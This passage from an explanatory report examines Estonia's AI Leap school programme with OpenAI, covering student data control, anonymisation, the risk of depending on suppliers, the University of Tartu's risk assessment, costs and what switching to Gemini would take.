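In May 2026 Kallas told Politico that student data on the platform stay under Estonian control and that OpenAI can't use them to train its "broader models". She said researchers would study anonymised patterns of use. Politico mostly paraphrased her, so the exact wording may not be hers.

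Her account of the ban on training fits the other evidence. The Innovator had reported the same ban, and the memorandum requires one. But the memorandum also rules out training the application itself. The phrase "broader models" leaves open whether OpenAI could use students' chats to improve the learning app, which its developers keep testing and adjusting. One sentence in the California contract settles a similar question.

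If the contracts follow the chain that Reinthal described, Estonian schools decide what the data are for, so "Estonian control" is true in the legal sense. The data may still be held outside Estonia. Nobody has publicly named the agreed data centres, and OpenAI's standard terms allow transfers outside Europe. Under the same terms, if a law enforcement authority orders OpenAI to hand over data, the company promises to inform its customer only if the law permits.

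Her description of the research is harder to reconcile with the December request. Kallas spoke of anonymised patterns, but one of her examples was what students ask, and finding that out requires analysing the content of their messages. The ministry planned to give researchers such content after filtering. Researchers would then know more about a student's chats than the student's teacher, who may not open them.

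The word "anonymised" is also doubtful. Under guidance from Andmekaitse Inspektsioon, data are anonymous only when the person can no longer be identified. If someone with additional information could still connect the data to a student, the data are pseudonymised and remain personal data. Linking a chat to a student's other records requires a code or some other way of knowing that both belong to the same person. Removing names is not enough, since a message about a rare illness at a small school might identify its writer to anyone who knows them.

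The difference could have an innocent explanation. Kallas gave the interview almost four months after the Inspectorate sent its questions, and the ministry may have changed its plan by then. The researchers might link the records and then destroy the code before they begin their analysis, which could make the data anonymous by the time they study them. Or Kallas or Politico may have shortened a complicated procedure to one familiar word. The ministry could clear this up by publishing the final research plan, including who holds the code and when they delete it.

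## Does the arrangement make Estonian schools dependent on their suppliers?

A customer is dependent on a supplier when switching would be so costly or disruptive that the supplier can shape price, terms or content. Estonian classrooms do not seem to be dependent yet. Most of the invited students did not use the learning app in May 2026, and teachers could have taught without it. The AI Leap Foundation is more exposed, because it built the students' app on OpenAI's technology and made the company a partner in its research. Its exposure will grow if the programme succeeds, since Visak plans to make proven practices a lasting part of the national school system from 2027/28.

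Estonian schools have depended on their suppliers before. In *Estonia's education system in the winds of technological and legal change*, a chapter of the Estonian Human Development Report, Kikkas and Saadjärv write that education long relied on a few large companies for several important tools. This led to vendor lock-in, where customers face considerable costs if they give up a product. Riin Saadjärv is the ministry official who described the failed talks with Mistral, so the danger is familiar within Kallas's ministry.

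### The University of Tartu's risk assessment

The foundation commissioned the University of Tartu's Centre for Ethics to study the programme's risks. The work ran from 22 January to 30 June 2026, according to TI-Hüpe. The foundation announced the results on 17 September in a press release, which the teachers' newspaper published as *Tartu ülikooli eetikakeskuse töörühma analüüs toob esile tehisaru peamised riskid hariduses* (2026).

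Margit Sutrop, who heads the centre, led the work with Katrin Laas-Mikko, a specialist in AI ethics. Sutrop is also the member of parliament who had asked in September 2025 whether anyone outside the foundation could learn the terms of OpenAI's contract. The other members were Dan Bogdanov and Liina Kamm of the Estonian technology company Cybernetica, the media researcher Andra Siibak, and Henrik Trasberg. As a justice ministry adviser, Trasberg had helped explain the new AI rules to parliament. He now works at the European Commission's AI Office.

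The foundation calls the analysis independent, which is only partly fair because the foundation ordered it and Sutrop's university leads the trial of the app. But the foundation probably would not have picked an MP who had pressed officials about its contract if it only wanted reassurance. The group also criticised the law that Trasberg had worked on. One of the risks the group identified is that schools may have too little control to meet their legal duties.

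The group studied the app, interviewed key people and read documents about the programme, which may or may not have included the OpenAI contract. For each risk, it worked out possible causes, consequences and effects on educational goals and ethical values. It then described existing and further measures and named who should carry them out.

It identified 12 risks in three groups:

- Educational risks, such as less reliable assessment and a weaker role for the teacher.
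- Societal risks, to the Estonian language and culture, shared values and human contact.
- Technology and governance risks, such as data breaches, rising costs and interruptions to the service.

These are scenarios that the group did not claim would necessarily happen. It concluded that AI can strengthen Estonian education considerably, but only if educational goals guide the technology. Four of the 12 risks concern suppliers most directly.

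### Whose values does the app carry?

The group warned that an app controlled by an outside provider may convey values that conflict with those of the Estonian state. A language model's answers depend on the text it learned from and on its developer's rules about what it should say. The foundation can give the model its own instructions, but OpenAI can change the model and the developer's rules.

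In GovInsider's *Estonia exercises sovereignty in its ministry-led AI movement for schools*, Visak gave the example of a student in danger, for whom advice to call 911 is useless. The student needs to hear about 112, Estonia's emergency number, and local youth services. He said the foundation was "pushing our partners" to adapt such safety rules for under-18s. A wrong phone number is easy to spot and correct, but a slanted account of Estonian history would be harder to notice, especially for a 16-year-old new to the subject.

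Õpetajate Leht's *Kas tehisaru toob Vene propaganda koolitundi?* (2026) describes a related test by Dosimeter, a Berlin research group, which asked ten AI assistants about ten false claims spread by Russian propaganda. Of about 1,000 answers, 12.5% used Kremlin propaganda channels as sources. The test didn't cover the learning app, and an answer may cite a propaganda site to refute it. The figure therefore doesn't show how often students would be misled, but it is a good reason to run a similar test on the app.

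Estonia has started building the means to do so. The model tests at the Institute of the Estonian Language already cover culture and safety, and the institute also contributes a collection of Estonian texts and data for comparing models. If the institute repeated its tests after every major update, it could notice when a model got worse. OpenAI would still have to fix any problem the tests revealed, and it has more reason to hurry if the foundation can credibly threaten to leave.

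### What does the programme cost?

The group's second supplier risk is that a provider raises its price until the app becomes a burden on the state budget. Outsiders can't tell how serious this risk is, because the price the foundation pays OpenAI is not public and the only available figures are for the whole programme.

Apolitical puts the pilot year's budget at €4 million, half from Kallas's ministry and half from private partners, including the telecoms company Telia. *Estonia expands AI in schools with ChatGPT Edu rollout*, an article that draws on the Financial Times, gives €3.2 million for the first year, rising to €6 million in 2026. The sources may be covering different periods: €3.2 million and €6 million look like budgets for the calendar years 2025 and 2026, and the pilot's school year straddled both, so one would expect its cost to fall between them. The gap could also be due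 to an early plan that later grew. The published figures aren't enough to tell which explanation is right.

The size of the private contribution is also unclear. Half of €4 million is €2 million, but Visak's slides from August 2026 put private support at "over €1 million" from more than 30 supporters, while still stating a 50% share. "Over €1 million" could mean €2 million, but some of the promised money may not have arrived, or some of the contribution may not be cash, since the slides also credit companies and founders with know-how. This matters for dependence because if donors lost interest, the state would have to cover their half or shrink the programme.

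Dividing €4 million among roughly 20,000 students and 4,900 teachers gives about €160 each. That presumably covers training and staff as well as software, so OpenAI's average price per person is probably well below €160.

The bill could rise even if OpenAI doesn't raise its price. With the students and teachers joining in 2026/27, the programme would cover about 66,000 people, up from about 25,000, not counting the basic-school teachers. If OpenAI charges per account, the foundation will owe it far more. The company may instead offer volume discounts or charge a flat fee, but nobody outside the deal can check. A bigger customer can also bargain harder if it is able to switch to another supplier.

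### What if the service fails?

The third risk is that a service behind the app fails and disrupts teaching. A short outage today would be a nuisance, but a teacher who had planned a lesson around the app could switch to a textbook or, if the fault lay with OpenAI, to Gemini. An outage would do more harm once teachers had built homework and feedback around the app, which is roughly what the programme hopes they will do.

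A lasting loss of access would be worse. Õpetajate Leht's *Õppejõu pilgu läbi* (2026) calls the current situation unstable, because a tool that was free in spring may cost money by autumn, come with new limits, or be blocked by an organisation. A contract should protect AI Leap better than an individual teacher with a free account, but how much better depends on its notice periods and exit terms, which aren't public.

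In its September press release, the foundation listed dependence on outside providers among the risks. It said it was already addressing several of these risks by working with Estonian education researchers on the app's teaching principles, training teachers, supporting groups of colleagues in schools, and testing models with the language institute. These measures are sensible, but apart from the model tests, they would do little to help if OpenAI doubled its price or withdrew the product.

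### Would an Estonian app be safer?

The arrangement does not necessarily make Estonian schools dependent on their suppliers. The group's fourth supplier risk is that a home-built app might be less secure and of lower quality. This warning is more persuasive because two of the group's members come from an Estonian technology company and might have been expected to favour home-built systems.

Bogdanov (2025) had made a related argument about the whole digital state in slides for a September talk. Some Estonian registers may no longer exist on paper, so losing the data would be disastrous. Estonia can spread a system over several data centres at home, but there is far more infrastructure abroad. He concluded that the country must consider using foreign infrastructure for resilience and to keep costs down.

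Organisations have options between renting ChatGPT and building a rival. In *Tehisaru kratid on avalikku sektorit juba aastaid toetanud*, an article on AI in the public sector, Bogdanov says an organisation can download a model and run it on its own machines, or agree with a developer to use the developer's model locally. Either would help keep sensitive messages within the organisation. But whoever provides the service must then stop unsuitable material from reaching the model and prevent important decisions from being based on wrong answers. The provider could in theory share that responsibility with the developer by contract, Bogdanov says, but developers aren't always willing.

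The language institute planned a tender worth an estimated €600,000 for Keelekratt, an app to teach and test Estonian as a second language, mainly in grades 7 to 9 (ERR News, *AI chatbot planned to take on Estonian as a second language*). That is 15% of AI Leap's pilot budget for an app in one subject. It suggests that Estonia can afford to commission its own school software, though such an app may still need someone else's language model.

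### What would replacing OpenAI require?

If OpenAI announced a steep price rise next spring and the foundation wanted to move students to another service by September, Google's Gemini would be the obvious replacement because Google already has an agreement with AI Leap. Anthropic would be much less prepared to step in, since it has no known agreement with the programme and had no part in building the app. GovInsider had reported otherwise but corrected its article in April 2026.

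The foundation would first have to check that Gemini was good enough. This is probably the easiest step, because Estonia already has the institute's tests and the 19 criteria for how the app should behave, and can use both on any company's model.

Next, developers would have to reproduce the app's behaviour. AI Leap's own research and development team adjusts the app's system instructions, the text a model receives before a conversation begins. The team could give Gemini the same instructions, but Gemini may follow them differently. A prompt that makes ChatGPT ask one useful question might make Gemini ask five, and students already complain about too many questions. If OpenAI has also altered the model itself for Estonia, those changes would stay with OpenAI. The public can't see how much of the app's behaviour comes from the instructions and how much from any changes to the model.

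Some of the app's character is subtle. The e-Governance Academy, an Estonian organisation that advises on digital government, reports that the app emphasises students' beliefs about learning and metacognition, or how they think about their own thinking. The app should also recognise warning signs in a chat and direct the student to Estonian support services, which Apolitical describes as a condition for using it in schools. The foundation could release a replacement that asks a few clumsy questions and improve it later, but its responses to students who mention self-harm would have to be reliable from the start.

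Switching to Google would also involve paperwork. Each school is responsible for its students' data, so it would need to know what Google does with them. The foundation might have to amend its contracts with all 130 schools that signed up for the app. Students would need new accounts and might lose their old conversations.

Teachers would also have to adjust. In the programme's spring survey, most used ChatGPT and a third also used Gemini, according to Õpetajate Leht. Those who used Gemini would have a head start, but most teachers would have to learn a new tool or revise material they had written for ChatGPT. Kikkas and Saadjärv recommend teaching transferable skills, which would make a change easier.

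The research may be the hardest part of the programme to move to another supplier. The University of Tartu's trial is testing an app that runs on OpenAI's technology. If the app's model changed halfway through, the researchers could not easily tell whether a difference in learning came from the old model, the new one or the disruption. A second cycle of the study is due to begin in 2026/27, with impact results in 2027/28. Unless the researchers plan for a change of supplier, the foundation has a scientific reason to stay with OpenAI at least until then, which weakens its bargaining position in the meantime.

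None of these steps looks impossible, and some may be under way, since the slides list a Gemini learning app among the programme's technical work. A working student version of Gemini would greatly reduce dependence on OpenAI, but it would do much less to reduce dependence on large American companies, since both suppliers are American. To reduce that dependence, Estonia would need a European supplier or a model it could run itself.

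### What does OpenAI gain?

Money is probably a small part of the deal's appeal to OpenAI, since even the programme's entire pilot budget would be trivial for the company. OpenAI also gets a national customer with a strong reputation for schooling, a large trial, and tens of thousands of young people who may keep using ChatGPT as adults.

Through Education for Countries, OpenAI works with several governments on AI in schools and universities, and can show each new one what the others have done. According to Park's summary, OpenAI's November 2026 report on these partnerships covers Estonia, Slovakia, Greece and Italy, and the chapter on setting national goals opens with Kallas's "worst option" remark. Kallas made the remark in defence of her own policy, and OpenAI uses it in its case to other governments.

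Greece is the report's example of a government setting rules. In May 2026 two Greek ministries issued a joint decision on AI in secondary schools. Participation is voluntary for schools, but the decision requires supervision by trained teachers, a privacy risk assessment before the tools arrive, and an AI coordinator in each participating school. It also bans profiling of students and teachers, which Estonian law allows within limits. So working with OpenAI evidently doesn't force a government to accept one set of rules. The report also cites the Slovak education ministry's work with Aricoma, an IT company, as an example of a partnership suited to local conditions.

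OpenAI sensibly advises governments to count the full cost when they buy AI for schools. That should include the cost of leaving the supplier.

The foundation also hopes to export the programme, and Visak's plan for 2027/28 includes a model that other countries can use. Emanuele Bardone of the University of Tartu is more doubtful. In *Is Estonia leading the world with school AI?*, a podcast episode from Education Technology Society, he discusses how the Estonian government was able to take this approach and why other countries might struggle to repeat it. The title of Bardone and Forsler's (2026) article on AI Leap in *Learning, Media and Technology* presents the programme as "navigating uncertainty through the production of education futures", which is a useful way to view it while its main results are still to come.

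Another chapter of the Estonian Human Development Report (2025) warns more bluntly, with a pun on the programme's Estonian name, that TI-Hüpe must not turn into "AI hype" of doubtful value. It argues that Estonia must be ready to make extremely flexible decisions to avoid this. A country loses that flexibility if changing supplier becomes too expensive.

Visak's general defence is that staying out would not make Estonia independent either. "We got to start steering", he told GovInsider, because otherwise the market and private companies would do it. He has a point, since students had no say in how the commercial chatbots they already used behaved. The foundation has at least got OpenAI to help build something that behaves differently. Its future influence depends on whether OpenAI believes the foundation could leave. Publishing how a Gemini version scores on the same 19 criteria would be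 an easy way to show that it could.
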